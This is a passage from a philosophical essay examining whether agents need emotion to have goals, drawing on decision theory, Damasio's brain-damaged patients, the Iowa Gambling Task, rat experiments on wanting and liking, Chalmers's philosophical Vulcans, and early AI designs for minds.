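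Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object that invariance conflicts with the decision theory that Lewis was using. In that theory, the desirability of a statement measures how welcome the news of its truth would be, and things you already know are worth 0 as news. Suppose you value surviving today 1,000 units more than dying. If you thought your chances were even, news that you would survive would be worth 500, and news that you would die would be worth −500. If you were already 99.9 per cent sure of surviving, the values would be 1 and −999, because their average, weighted by probability, must be 0:

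0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−999) = 0

The value of the good news has fallen from 500 to 1, and it reaches 0 when you become certain. But you want to live as much as before, because the gap between surviving and dying is still 1,000.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis anyway, for a different reason. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, and both fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and equally certain about Bob. You also find saving both about twice as desirable as saving one. If how strongly you desire something had to equal the probability that it is good, the probability that saving both would be good would be almost 2, but no probability can be greater than 1.

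The obvious repair is to let goodness come in degrees, so that saving two friends can be twice as good as saving one. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to how much good she expects from them, and he thought that both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that a Humean could accept such a thesis because it describes how a rational person's desires and beliefs fit together without specifying which of them moves her. Hume's opponents may not have lost much in any case, since according to *Absolute value as belief* (2010), Ruth Weintraub has shown that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's formulation of their view.

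### Warm and cold desires

Neither Lewis nor his critics needed to mention feeling. In the theorem, V measures how much you want something, whether or not the desire involves any feeling. If Lewis had proved that beliefs about goodness can't set goals, he would have shown that setting goals requires desire, but not that it requires emotion. Galef would still need to add that every desire is, or depends on, an emotion, which Smith and Lewis both reject.

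Sinhababu's theory helps her most, because it holds that every human goal depends on a state that would cause pleasure or displeasure in the right circumstances. But that state need not be an emotion. Sinhababu says that the dispositions to feel guilt or horror contain desires and also have other properties, so something could be a desire without being either disposition. He also limits his theory to human beings and accepts that people can act without feeling anything at the time.

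It would be a bigger problem for Galef if Kant or Scanlon were right, even if everyone who did their duty felt something. If Kant was right about respect, a person can have a feeling every time she acts morally without getting her goal from it. So even if Galef found feelings wherever people pursue goals, she would still have to show that the goals depend on the feelings.

Lewis's hiring case shows why it is hard to test whether a desire depends on feeling. If you stopped liking Neiss and disliking Meane, you would still vote for Meane, and more easily, because you would have lost only the two warm attitudes that favored Neiss. But your cold desire to hire the best philosopher may have depended on other feelings, such as pleasure in good philosophy or years of caring about the department. To find out, we would have to know how you would vote if you had lost the capacity for those feelings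 too.

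## Evidence from brain damage and from animal learning

Nobody can remove a voter's feelings to see how she would then vote, but tumours, strokes and accidents have greatly reduced some people's capacity to feel. Galef cited the patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio as evidence that people need emotion to weigh their options. Their cases can also be used to test her main claim, that humans need emotions to form goals. If she is right, people who lose most of their feelings should lose most of their goals, or at least stop forming new ones.

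### Elliot

The best-known of these patients is a man whom Damasio, in *Descartes' Error*, calls Elliot. A tumour the size of a small orange had pressed up into his frontal lobes, and surgeons removed it along with the tissue it had damaged. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, was damaged most. Elliot is generally thought to be EVR, the patient Paul Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. According to Schneider and Koenigs (2017), EVR had the operation at 35 and had until then been prudent and responsible at home and at work.

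Elliot's IQ was still in the superior range afterwards, and his memory, language and attention were normal. He did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which most patients with frontal damage find hard because they have to notice when the rule for sorting the cards has changed. He also knew how people ought to behave. When researchers asked how someone who had broken a spouse's flower pot could keep the peace, he gave as many sensible answers as healthy people did. In another test, they described a newcomer who ended up with many good friends in the neighbourhood, and he worked out the steps the newcomer could have taken to make them.

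Yet he needed prompting to get ready for work. When he had to sort a client's documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. He lost that job and then others. Against his friends' warnings, he put all his savings into a business with a disreputable partner and went bankrupt. He divorced, remarried and divorced again.

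It took Damasio some time to notice how little Elliot felt. Elliot described his own ruin like an uninvolved spectator, and Damasio thought the story pained him more than it pained Elliot. After looking at pictures of burning houses and injured people, Elliot said that he no longer had any reaction, good or bad, to subjects that had once moved him strongly.

### Did Elliot lack goals?

After his operation, Elliot went into several kinds of business, from home-building to investment management, and invested his life savings in one of them. He could evidently form new goals, since he wanted something from these businesses and setting them up took a long series of steps towards an outcome. He also began to collect junk, though that might have been a compulsion.

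His trouble with the documents also suggests that he still had goals. Someone who spends an afternoon choosing a filing system wants to file the papers well, and is pursuing that goal too thoroughly. Elliot failed to keep that small goal below the larger one of getting the day's work done. Eslinger and Damasio reported that EVR could take hours to decide where to eat. He clearly wanted dinner, and he compared menus and seating plans and drove to the restaurants to see how busy they were, but he still couldn't choose.

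An older case is less clear. Damasio describes a New York stockbroker, known as patient A, who lost much of both frontal lobes in an operation that the neurologist Richard Brickner reported in 1932. Patient A kept making plans to return to work but never carried out even the simplest of them. He may have wanted to go back but been unable to start, or he may only have liked talking about it.

Elliot hadn't lost all feeling, either. He was quietly humorous, had rare and brief outbursts of anger, and would drop one task for another he found more captivating. A defender of Galef can therefore attribute Elliot's goals to the emotions he still had. But if goals depended closely on feeling, we would expect someone who felt as little as Elliot to start far fewer projects than he did.

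Damasio used Elliot's case to explain bad decisions, not missing goals. At the end of one session, after listing many workable ways to handle a situation, Elliot smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio suspected that Elliot's reasoning was too cold-blooded to give different options different values. All twelve patients of this kind that his team had studied made poor decisions and had flat feelings. This suggests a link, but one injury can damage two abilities merely because they depend on neighbouring parts of the brain. A stroke, for example, often takes away both speech and the use of the right hand, although neither ability depends on the other.

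### The pen, the wallet and the appointment book

In the talk transcribed in *Communicating rationality to the public*, Galef says Damasio offered a patient a pen or a cheap wallet as he was leaving. The man took about twenty minutes to choose the wallet, and later left a message asking if he could come back the next day for the pen instead. Galef doesn't say where Damasio tells this story.

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio tells a similar story about a patient who was offered two dates for his next visit. The patient took out his appointment book and spent most of half an hour considering his other engagements, the possible weather and anything else that might matter. The researchers finally told him to come on the second date. He said "That's fine" and left. Damasio doesn't say that this patient was Elliot. In Radiolab's *Overcome By Emotion* (2010), the science writer Jonah Lehrer and the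 host Jad Abumrad describe Elliot spending half an hour deciding whether to sign a contract in blue or black ink.

The differences matter for Galef's argument. Her patient chooses and then changes his mind, as if he couldn't settle what he wanted. Damasio's patient accepted a date as soon as someone gave him one, and showed no regret. He wanted to come back, and both dates served that goal about equally well. Damasio thinks most of us would have sensed that comparing the dates was a ridiculous waste of time and picked one, but that the patient lacked this signal. On that reading, he had a goal but didn't know when to stop deliberating.

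The researchers could have learned more by offering the patient $20 to come on the earlier date. If he had accepted at once, that would have meant he ranked the two dates equally. If he had kept comparing them, he might have been unable to rank them at all, which would be better evidence that preferences need feeling.

The same patient had driven to the laboratory the day before on icy roads. He saw the driver in front skid on a patch of ice, brake in panic and end up in a ditch, then drove calmly over the same patch, following the proper procedure. Damasio thinks the patient's lack of fear was an advantage. The patient resembles the imaginary courier on the icy bridge. He wanted to reach the laboratory and took care to stay on the road, apparently without fear. We don't know whether he would have wanted to arrive if he had never been able to feel anything.

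### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio explains these failures with "somatic markers". When you consider an option, your brain revives some of the bodily reaction that accompanied similar outcomes in the past. If a business partner once cheated you, your stomach may tighten at the thought of a similar deal, and you drop the idea before working out the details. You then have fewer options to compare. A marker can be unconscious, and according to *Unconscious knowledge*, the brain more often bypasses the body by using an "as-if body loop".

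To test the idea, Damasio and Daniel Tranel measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. Patients with frontal damage responded normally to a sudden noise. They then watched slides, most of them bland but some disturbing. Healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain responded to the disturbing slides, but the patients with frontal damage did not. They could still describe what was frightening, disgusting or sad in the pictures. One said he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but they didn't.

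Damasio also gives a general argument, which sounds like Galef's:

1. To create order among the available possibilities, the brain must rank them.
2. Ranking them requires criteria, in other words values or preferences.
3. Somatic markers provide the criteria.

But Damasio adds that the markers *express* preferences, which people partly inherit and partly acquire. The preferences must exist for the markers to express them. He traces them to "basic preferences inherent in biological regulation", such as those for well-being and the absence of pain, and says that people acquire further goals from these. In his theory, preferences influence a decision through emotion, but emotion isn't their only source.

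Rolls makes a related objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He calls the hypothesis a weakened version of James's theory of emotion, and points out that the bodily response comes only after the brain has evaluated the rewards and punishments. If so, the response can't give an outcome its value, though it may still affect which outcome the person pursues.

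### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, working with Damasio, designed a card game to reproduce the patients' everyday failures in the laboratory. He and his colleagues published the first results in 1994. The player receives $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player doesn't know this. Every card wins money, and some cards also carry a penalty.

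| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B therefore lose $25 a card on average, while C and D gain $25. Someone who took 60 cards from the bad decks and 40 from the good ones would expect to lose 60 × 25 − 40 × 25 = $500. Healthy players sampled all the decks and gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage took more cards from A and B.

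The patients favoured the decks with the larger immediate wins, which suggests that they wanted money but were bad at getting it, since a player who didn't care about the money would have had no reason to favour any deck. Other findings support this. *The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension* notes that immediate rewards and punishments still influence what such patients do. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) describes a study in which such patients showed skin responses when they won or lost, but not when they were about to choose from a bad deck.

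In 1997 Bechara's team reported a second experiment, with ten healthy people and six patients. The researchers measured skin conductance while the players were deciding, and regularly interrupted the game to ask what they thought was going on. Before the healthy players could say that the bad decks were worse, they began to sweat when about to choose from them, and began to avoid them. Three of the healthy players never worked out the rules but still chose well. Three of the patients kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

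Those three patients had the right belief and presumably wanted to win, yet they acted against both, like a smoker who wants to be healthy and knows what cigarettes do but lights another. If missing emotion explains their choices, people may need emotion to make a future loss count against a present gain. That role would be important, but it assumes the person already has a goal.

In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the claim that healthy players choose well before they know why. They replaced Bechara's broad questions with detailed ones about how good each deck was and what it was likely to pay. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough knowledge to justify their choices. The early sweating might therefore result from knowing which decks are dangerous, and needn't steer people away from them. Bechara and his colleagues replied that their hypothesis didn't require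 the markers to work without conscious knowledge, and that the patients chose badly even with such knowledge.

The sweating may also be a response to the size of the stakes. When Ian Tomb and colleagues changed the decks in 2002 so that the good ones had the larger wins and penalties, players sweated more before choosing from the good decks. People with pure autonomic failure, whose bodies largely fail to produce such responses, have played the game without impairment. Damasio's defenders can say that these people's brains used the as-if loop, but if markers needn't show up in the body, measuring sweat is a poor test of whether someone has them.

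A simpler explanation is that the patients may have lost money because they were slow to unlearn their first preference, rather than because they couldn't respond emotionally to future consequences. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, leaving the player $800 ahead, but the ninth card costs $1,250. To do well, players have to give up a preference that was reasonable at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the bad decks' penalties came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people.

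A bad score isn't specific to ventromedial damage either, because injuries in other parts of the brain can also impair performance, according to *The Level and Nature of Impairment on the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 meta-analysis. Mood may matter too. Studies cited in *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states* found that people in positive moods did better on decision tasks and people in negative moods did worse, although they all had the same goal of doing well on the task.

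### Inconsistent preferences

The card game requires people to learn hidden odds, so a player may do badly because of trouble with learning rather than with valuing. In 2007 Fellows and Farah avoided this problem by asking people only which of two foods, famous people or colours they preferred, with nothing to win or lose. Patients with ventromedial damage violated transitivity (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. The same patients had no special difficulty comparing how things looked.

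Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) found a similar problem when people chose between combinations of chocolate bars and cartons of juice. People with ventromedial damage made more inconsistent choices than healthy people. Suppose a man chooses two bars and two juices when he could have had four bars and one juice. Later he chooses three bars and one juice when he could have had two of each. If he prefers more chocolate to less, he must like four bars and one juice better than three bars and one juice. His first choice then implies that he prefers two of each to three bars and one juice, but his second implies the opposite, so no single set of utilities fits both choices.

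These experiments bear more directly on Galef's argument than the card game does, because she claims that ranking one outcome above another takes feeling. Inconsistent rankings would be some evidence for her if a loss of feeling caused them, but neither experiment showed that it did. The damaged area may compare values whether or not those values come from feeling. The patients' choices were also less orderly but not random, so they still had preferences, whereas Galef's "Meh!" person has none.

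### Patients who start almost nothing

In *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, pjeby calls the undead assassin Kai, his model of a mind without emotion, an "apathetic zombie". Some patients are like this, though Elliot, with all his businesses, was not. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described people who did almost nothing of their own accord after damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit or loss of psychic self-activation, and Michel Habib, another French neurologist, calls it athymhormia.

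According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, these patients rarely move or speak spontaneously, say that their minds are empty, and lose interest in what used to motivate them. But they can act for a while when someone prompts them. One man in the French reports stood with his hands on a lawnmower for 45 minutes, unable to start, but began as soon as his son told him to.

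These patients are the best human evidence for Galef's claim. Their feelings often fade along with their initiative, as she would expect. *The Possible Role of Apathy on Conflict Monitoring* says that they usually take little pleasure in anything and that their emotional reactions are weak and brief. Some have no intellectual impairment, so a general loss of reasoning can't explain why these patients do so little.

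But the man had presumably gone to the lawnmower because he meant to cut the grass. He seems to have had the goal but lacked whatever would start him moving. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes the same problem in people with adynamia, a loss of drive after brain injury, who often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't begin. A patient who is asked to carry out a task with several steps also has to choose each step with the end in mind, so he is pursuing a goal even though someone else may have supplied it.

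An experiment by Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) makes one reply a defender could give less plausible, namely that a request arouses just enough feeling to get the patient moving. The researchers asked 13 people with auto-activation deficit and 13 people with Parkinson's disease to squeeze a handgrip. When told how hard to squeeze, the two groups did about equally well. When they could win more money by squeezing harder, the people with Parkinson's disease squeezed harder for larger sums, but those with auto-activation deficit didn't. Yet the two groups had similar skin responses to the sums.

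Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had cut the link between valuing a reward and acting on it. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* also describes the deficit as a failure to turn value into action, regardless of how well the person can value things. If that is right, these patients don't show what happens to people without emotion, because they still had the part of emotion that the experimenters measured. But slightly sweaty skin is weak evidence of feeling, especially in someone who says his mind is empty.

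Damasio recommends looking for double dissociations, in which damage at one site impairs one ability and spares another, while damage at a second site does the reverse. Elliot and the handgrip patients come close to one. Patients like Elliot had no skin response to disturbing pictures, but he started one venture after another. The handgrip patients responded to money but hardly started anything. The comparison is rough, because pictures and money are different tests, but it suggests that emotional response and initiative depend on partly separate brain systems.

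### Wanting without liking

Experiments on animals have separated the two more clearly. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, measures how much rats enjoy a taste by watching their facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter liquids, much as human babies do. He calls the response he measures this way "liking" and the motivation to pursue a reward "wanting". He puts both words in quotation marks because either process can occur unconsciously.

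Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy as much as 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that handle reward. The rats would have starved surrounded by food if the experimenters hadn't fed them by tube. But when sugar touched their tongues, they licked their lips as much as ever. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues tested mutant mice with about 70 per cent more dopamine than normal between their nerve cells. These mice ran to a sweet reward faster than ordinary mice and were distracted less, but their faces showed no more enjoyment of it.

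The starving rats show that pleasure isn't enough to make an animal pursue something. They are also awkward for pleasure-based theories of desire, which seem to imply that a rat wants the food it won't pursue. The mutant mice show that pursuit can increase without any increase in pleasure. However, the mice did enjoy sugar, so a defender could say that this enjoyment first gave sugar its value.

That reply is harder to make about an experiment that Berridge published in 2013 with another colleague, Mike Robinson. Whenever a particular lever appeared, rats received a squirt of intensely salty water, and they soon learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it. The salt had always tasted nasty to them, so no remembered pleasure could have attracted them.

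But Berridge distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary wanting, which involves an idea of the outcome. "Wanting" is closer to a drive attached to a cue than to a goal. The rats nibbled the lever even though this didn't bring them any salt. Similarly, the sight of a syringe may draw an addict who no longer enjoys the drug and sincerely wants to give it up. So the experiment shows that an animal can feel a new pull without remembered pleasure, but not that it can acquire a goal that way.

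### Tasting the food again

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine discovered that actions animals choose for their outcomes follow a different rule. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. Rats that weren't hungry learned to press a lever for a food that was new to them. Balleine then made some of them hungry and put them back with the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The hungry rats pressed more than the others only if they had already eaten the food while hungry.

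Thirst has the same effect. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (2022) describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar water, or the reverse. When they were later thirsty instead, they worked harder for the sugar water only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty. Rats trained to work for food while hungry also keep pressing at first when they are full. This counts against Hull's formula, in which a change in drive should immediately change the strength of the response.

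In what Dickinson and Balleine call incentive learning, the rat's state changes and it learns how good the food now is by tasting it. Dickinson has told a similar story about himself. As a young man in Sicily he discovered watermelon, and later made himself ill on wine. The next day he went looking for more watermelon, and didn't realise that it now disgusted him until he found some.

An experiment by Balleine, Claire Garner and Dickinson (1995) suggests that the affective reaction itself matters. The rats worked for two different rewards and then became ill. Later they tasted one reward after receiving a drug that prevents nausea, and the other without the drug. When they could work for both again, they worked harder for the one they had tasted under the drug. The difference apparently came from how each reward made them feel when they tasted it again, since the drug left them with no less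 information about which reward came before the illness.

A fair test of Galef's argument would remove only the feeling, and this experiment comes close to doing that in rats. It is the strongest evidence from animals for her argument, because blocking an unpleasant reaction changed how much a rat valued a reward. But the drugged rats still had a goal, since they pursued a reward that they would otherwise have been more inclined to give up. Nausea is also a much simpler state than an emotion such as fear, and rats can't report what they feel.

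Incentive learning also shows that a goal can outlast the feeling that gave rise to it. A full rat still presses for food whose value it learned while hungry, much as the woman went to the drainage meeting when she no longer felt warmth towards her neighbour. These experiments support Galef if she means that affect helped to give an outcome its value in the past, but they count against her if she means that an agent has to feel something about the outcome while pursuing it.

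*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) extended this work to mice. Eleven mice went from two hours without food to sixteen, while five stayed at two. The researchers recorded how the mice licked sugar solution in their new state and how much they later worked for it. They concluded that the orbital frontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, updates the solution's value. Elliot's operation damaged the corresponding part of his brain on both sides. That might help to explain why he didn't learn from the disastrous results of his decisions, but a mouse's brain is only a rough guide to a human one, and making business decisions is different from valuing a sugar solution.

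### From rats and patients to other agents

People can learn the value of things in ways that rats can't. A woman who reads that her favourite brand of peanut butter is contaminated will throw it away without tasting it. A defender of Galef could fairly reply that her goal is instrumental, because she already wants to avoid being ill. Promises and justice are more important cases, since people can value them for their own sake. Nobody has done the equivalent of the nausea experiment with promises. That would mean blocking a child's feelings while she learned to keep promises, then checking whether she valued keeping them as an adult.

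*On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes the common assumption that evolution gave each species some innate rewards and punishments, such as meat for carnivores and pain for almost any animal. It then explores how animals might acquire other values through learning and from one another. A child could begin to value keeping promises because her parents praise her for it. She would probably enjoy the praise, so affect would be part of the explanation, but we don't know whether she could have acquired the value by copying her parents without enjoying anything.

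Damasio's patients are weak evidence on whether goals must come from emotion, because most of them grew up with normal feelings and may have kept the goals they formed then. Early injuries are more relevant. In 1948, Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton reported on a patient with frontal damage from around the time of birth. Damasio describes this case and says that people injured this young don't develop a normal personality or mature socially. Galef might predict this for social goals. But the damage could also have affected how they learned from other people, and someone with an abnormal personality can still have goals.

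So there is good evidence that affect can set and change the value of outcomes in rats, and some reason to think it does the same in people. The evidence doesn't show that every human goal depends on affect. Nor does it show this for every possible agent, because all these experiments and injuries involve mammals with similar brains. If damage to one part of such a brain stops a person or animal from acting, that part does something necessary for action in that kind of brain. A different kind of agent might do the same job in another way, as fish get oxygen without lungs.

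No number of apathetic patients could prove the universal claim, and a human counterexample would be hard to recognise. Every patient described here kept, or may have kept, some affect. If a patient appeared to have none, a defender of the claim could still reply, like pjeby, that the reaction was too faint to notice.

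## Agents without emotion, imagined and built

Even the patients with the flattest feelings kept, or may have kept, some affect, so they can't show whether an agent with none would have goals. Philosophers can describe such an agent and ask whether the description makes sense, and engineers can try to build one. A single success at either would refute the claim that every possible agent needs emotion to have goals, as long as the agent really has goals and lacks emotion. Most disputes are about one of those two conditions.

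### Philosophical Vulcans

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who perceive, think and act but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. *Star Trek*'s Vulcans, by contrast, presumably feel pain and have emotions they have learned to control. Chalmers uses his Vulcans in a debate about which beings matter morally, but their motives also bear on Galef's claim. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat good food because she enjoyed it. She might still aim to advance science or help the people around her because she judges it important, and that judgement may move her to act.

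Chalmers knows of no human like this. The closest case he mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of positive experiences, so a defender of Galef could trace her goals to those.

One objection is that philosophical Vulcans are impossible because every conscious state involves some affect. Chalmers replies that much of what we see and think seems neutral, and that a scale from bad to good presumably has a neutral point. Joshua Shepherd, in *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, considers a subtler version, that any sophisticated thinker would at least feel effort, curiosity or ease, which are slightly pleasant or unpleasant. He agrees that human thinking is full of such experiences. But to rule out Vulcans, the objector has to show that sophisticated thinking must involve these experiences in any being, which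 is much harder.

Another objection is that nothing would move a Vulcan to act. Chalmers finds a version of it in Kant's lectures on metaphysics, where Kant says that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would know about objects without being moved by them. Chalmers answers that people do many mundane things without any affect. He also cites Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking", and says that if motivation can occur without affect, it is hard to see why it couldn't occur in a being incapable of affect.

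That last step is weaker than it looks, because each of our unemotional actions may depend on values that we acquired through feeling. A woman might pay every one of her bills on a day when no money comes into her account, but it doesn't follow that she could have paid them all from an account that had never received any money. Berridge's "wanting" doesn't support that step either, because it is closer to a drive attached to a cue than to a goal.

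Chalmers needs only a coherent description of Vulcans, not human cases that prove they exist, and nobody has found a contradiction in his description. He can accept Hume's view that action requires desire because, following the philosopher Melinda Vadas, he distinguishes affective desires from non-affective ones and says that Vulcans have only non-affective desires. Someone who thinks all desires are affective will reject this, but then needs another name for the state that keeps a Vulcan in her laboratory until midnight.

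The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Shepherd quotes, imagines angels who have no feelings and aim to do certain things simply because they are right. He wonders whether "values" and "aims" are apt words for things an angel doesn't emotionally care about. For aims, at least, we can test this without relying on the word "care". An angel has a goal if, on her way to warn a village, she looks for a ford when she finds the bridge down, and turns back when she hears that the village has already been warned.

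Luke Roelofs, another philosopher, replied to Chalmers that the consciousness that matters is the kind that presents its subject with reasons for action. Pain does this when it presents a burned hand as something to pull away. A Vulcan's conscious judgement that a vaccine would save lives could do it too, without any pain or pleasure. Roelofs doesn't claim to know that Vulcans are possible but, according to Shepherd, considers the theories that would rule them out "neither obviously correct nor obviously false". Still, if Roelofs is right, such judgements could take the place of feeling in a Vulcan. She would then differ from Quinn's radio man, who turns on radios without seeing anything in favour of it.

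Shepherd asks why the judgement has to be conscious. He imagines a being that has a Vulcan's desires, values and plans but no consciousness, and he can't find a good reason to think that we would owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to this being. He is mainly asking whether such a being would deserve moral consideration, but the question also applies to motivation. If a Vulcan goes to the laboratory because she judges the vaccine important and is disposed to act on such judgements, an unconscious being could have both the judgement and the disposition. Semler (2025) similarly argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that consciousness isn't necessary for action or for responding to moral reasons. Chalmers thinks the Vulcan and the unconscious being differ morally, but he grants for the sake of argument that unconscious beings could have non-affective desires.

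### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are the converse of Vulcans. They are rooted to the ground and hope for sunshine, and they have feelings and desires but no disposition to act. A Weather Watcher who longs for the clouds to part therefore doesn't have that as a goal. If Strawson's description is coherent, having feelings isn't enough to have goals.

The Weather Watchers may still perform mental actions. Chalmers discusses a more extreme version, without affect or motivation, and notes that even these creatures might seem to want to think about the weather. A Weather Watcher who deliberately recalled last summer to cheer itself up would have a goal. It would be a pure case of feeling without goals only if it let its hopes and memories come and go without steering them.

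Together, the Vulcans and the Weather Watchers suggest that having feelings and pursuing goals are different things that usually occur together in us. The Weather Watchers are the more secure example, because most people have hoped for good weather while unable to do anything about it and so know roughly what a Weather Watcher's life would be like. Nobody has been a Vulcan, and someone who tries to imagine being one may unknowingly include a faint satisfaction at each discovery.

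### Would an unemotional reasoner do nothing?

*The Motivational Regress*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a reasoner without feelings would never get started. It describes a powerful and flexible reasoning system, the Planner, that has to decide what to do. If the Planner considers getting up to go to work, it can ask why, and answer that work brings in money. Then it can ask why money matters, and so on. According to the essay, the Planner will stall unless something has intrinsic value for it, and neither a bare bodily stimulus nor an overarching objective would stop the questions. Valence stops them, because it compels us without giving us an argument. The essay makes this claim about brains with an evolutionary history like ours, but the reasoning might seem to apply to any agent.

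Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in his 1895 dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles then needs another premise to link all three to the conclusion, and then another. The Tortoise lacks the disposition to draw conclusions from premises he accepts, and no premise can give it to him.

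Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the point to action in his 2008 essay "Created Already in Motion". He imagines a mind that believes that a toddler is on the train tracks, and that if a toddler is on the tracks, pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle". The mind can conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it won't act unless it also has a mechanism that passes whatever it considers fuzzle to the part that controls action. Adding the belief that one ought to do what is fuzzle would not help, because the mind could hold that belief and still not act.

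So the objection is right that a list of beliefs never produces an action by itself, but adding a feeling to the list doesn't produce one either. Suppose the mind feels a warm glow whenever it concludes that something is fuzzle. Unless the glow is connected to action, the mind will feel it and still not move the toddler. The patients who squeezed a handgrip for money may have been in a similar position, since their skin responded to the larger sums but they didn't squeeze any harder.

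A defender of Galef could reply that valence isn't just one more item on the list, because pain by its nature moves us. Perhaps it does, but then the regress stops because pain moves us, and something that isn't felt could have the same effect. A chess program lists the legal moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the move with the highest score. The scoring rule alone wouldn't make it play, but the program also contains an instruction to play the best move it has found, so it acts without needing a feeling.

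The essay's Planner is more flexible than a chess program, of course, and could question its own objective. But being able to ask why it should pursue something doesn't stop it from pursuing it. It would stall only if it were disposed to wait until every question had an answer, and designers could leave that disposition out. (Many people go to work without having worked out why money matters.)

The disposition to act on one's judgements may count as a desire in the broad sense, so this argument needn't contradict Hume. It also doesn't settle what the agent judges to be worth doing. *The Selfish Machine* points out that two equally intelligent beings could have very different aims or none, and that a being without aims might do nothing. A designer who wants an active machine therefore has to give it both the disposition to act on its judgements and some judgement about what is worth doing.

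### Emotion in designs for minds

In 1967 Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI, suggested that emotion is the mechanism that interrupts a mind when something urgent happens. A mind that can work on only a few things at a time needs to finish one task before it turns to the next, but it also has to be able to stop in an emergency. For example, if a man writing a letter smells smoke, fear makes him stop writing and look for the fire.

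On this theory, fear interrupts the man's old goal and gives him a new one, to find the fire. But the interruption is useful only because he has other needs, such as staying alive, and the theory doesn't say that fear created those needs. A smoke alarm wired to a robot's controller could change the robot's goal in the same way. If any such interrupt counts as fear, the robot is afraid, and we return to the dilemma about how broadly to use the word "emotion".

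In a 1981 paper called "Why Robots Will Have Emotions", Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher who works on AI, and Monica Croucher argued that goals come first and emotion is a by-product of pursuing many of them with limited resources. They argued that an intelligent robot would have many motives, limited time and an environment that kept surprising it. It would therefore need ways to produce new motives, compare them and let urgent ones interrupt its thinking. These mechanisms would sometimes put it into states like our emotions, even if nobody had designed it to have them.

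Scheutz (2002), in *Agents with or without Emotions?*, compares such states to a computer locking up because each of its processes is waiting for something another one holds. The computer's design makes this possible, even though no engineer put it there deliberately. He suggests that guilt and infatuation may arise in a similar way, when someone loses control of the processes that normally direct her thoughts. If so, he says, nobody could build a robot like Commander Data from *Star Trek*, who can think like a human but can't have the emotions that go with it.

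That result would be awkward for anyone who wants to use Data as a counterexample to Galef. She would be right that every agent with a mind like ours has emotions, but wrong about why, just as every car with a petrol engine gets hot but the heat isn't what makes it go. Simpler agents could still be counterexamples, because the argument applies only to agents that can reflect on their own thinking.

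Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, three researchers at IBM, disputed Sloman's account in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002) and wanted to make emotion a working part of the design. Sloman had proposed a mind with three layers, one that reacts, one that deliberates and one that monitors and manages the other two, and he denied that intelligence in the third layer required emotion. The IBM researchers thought such a mind needed something to coordinate its layers, help it respond to novel situations and let it learn new goals. Otherwise its designers would have to specify in advance what should trigger each response. They thought emotion did this in animals, and that a mind without it might be unworkable.

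They also doubted that unemotional thinking ever happens in people. Sloman had said that some emotions, such as guilt, need not involve the body. They replied that guilt produces measurable stress, and that people often fail to notice what their bodies are doing. This is a fair warning against relying on introspection, and it would apply to the woman who felt nothing as she left for the drainage meeting. But it is evidence only about people. For machines, they argue that nature's approach will probably be easier than the alternatives. They allow that designers could give the coordinating process another name, but say that this wouldn't change its function. That is true, but calling the process "emotion" wouldn't make it a feeling either.

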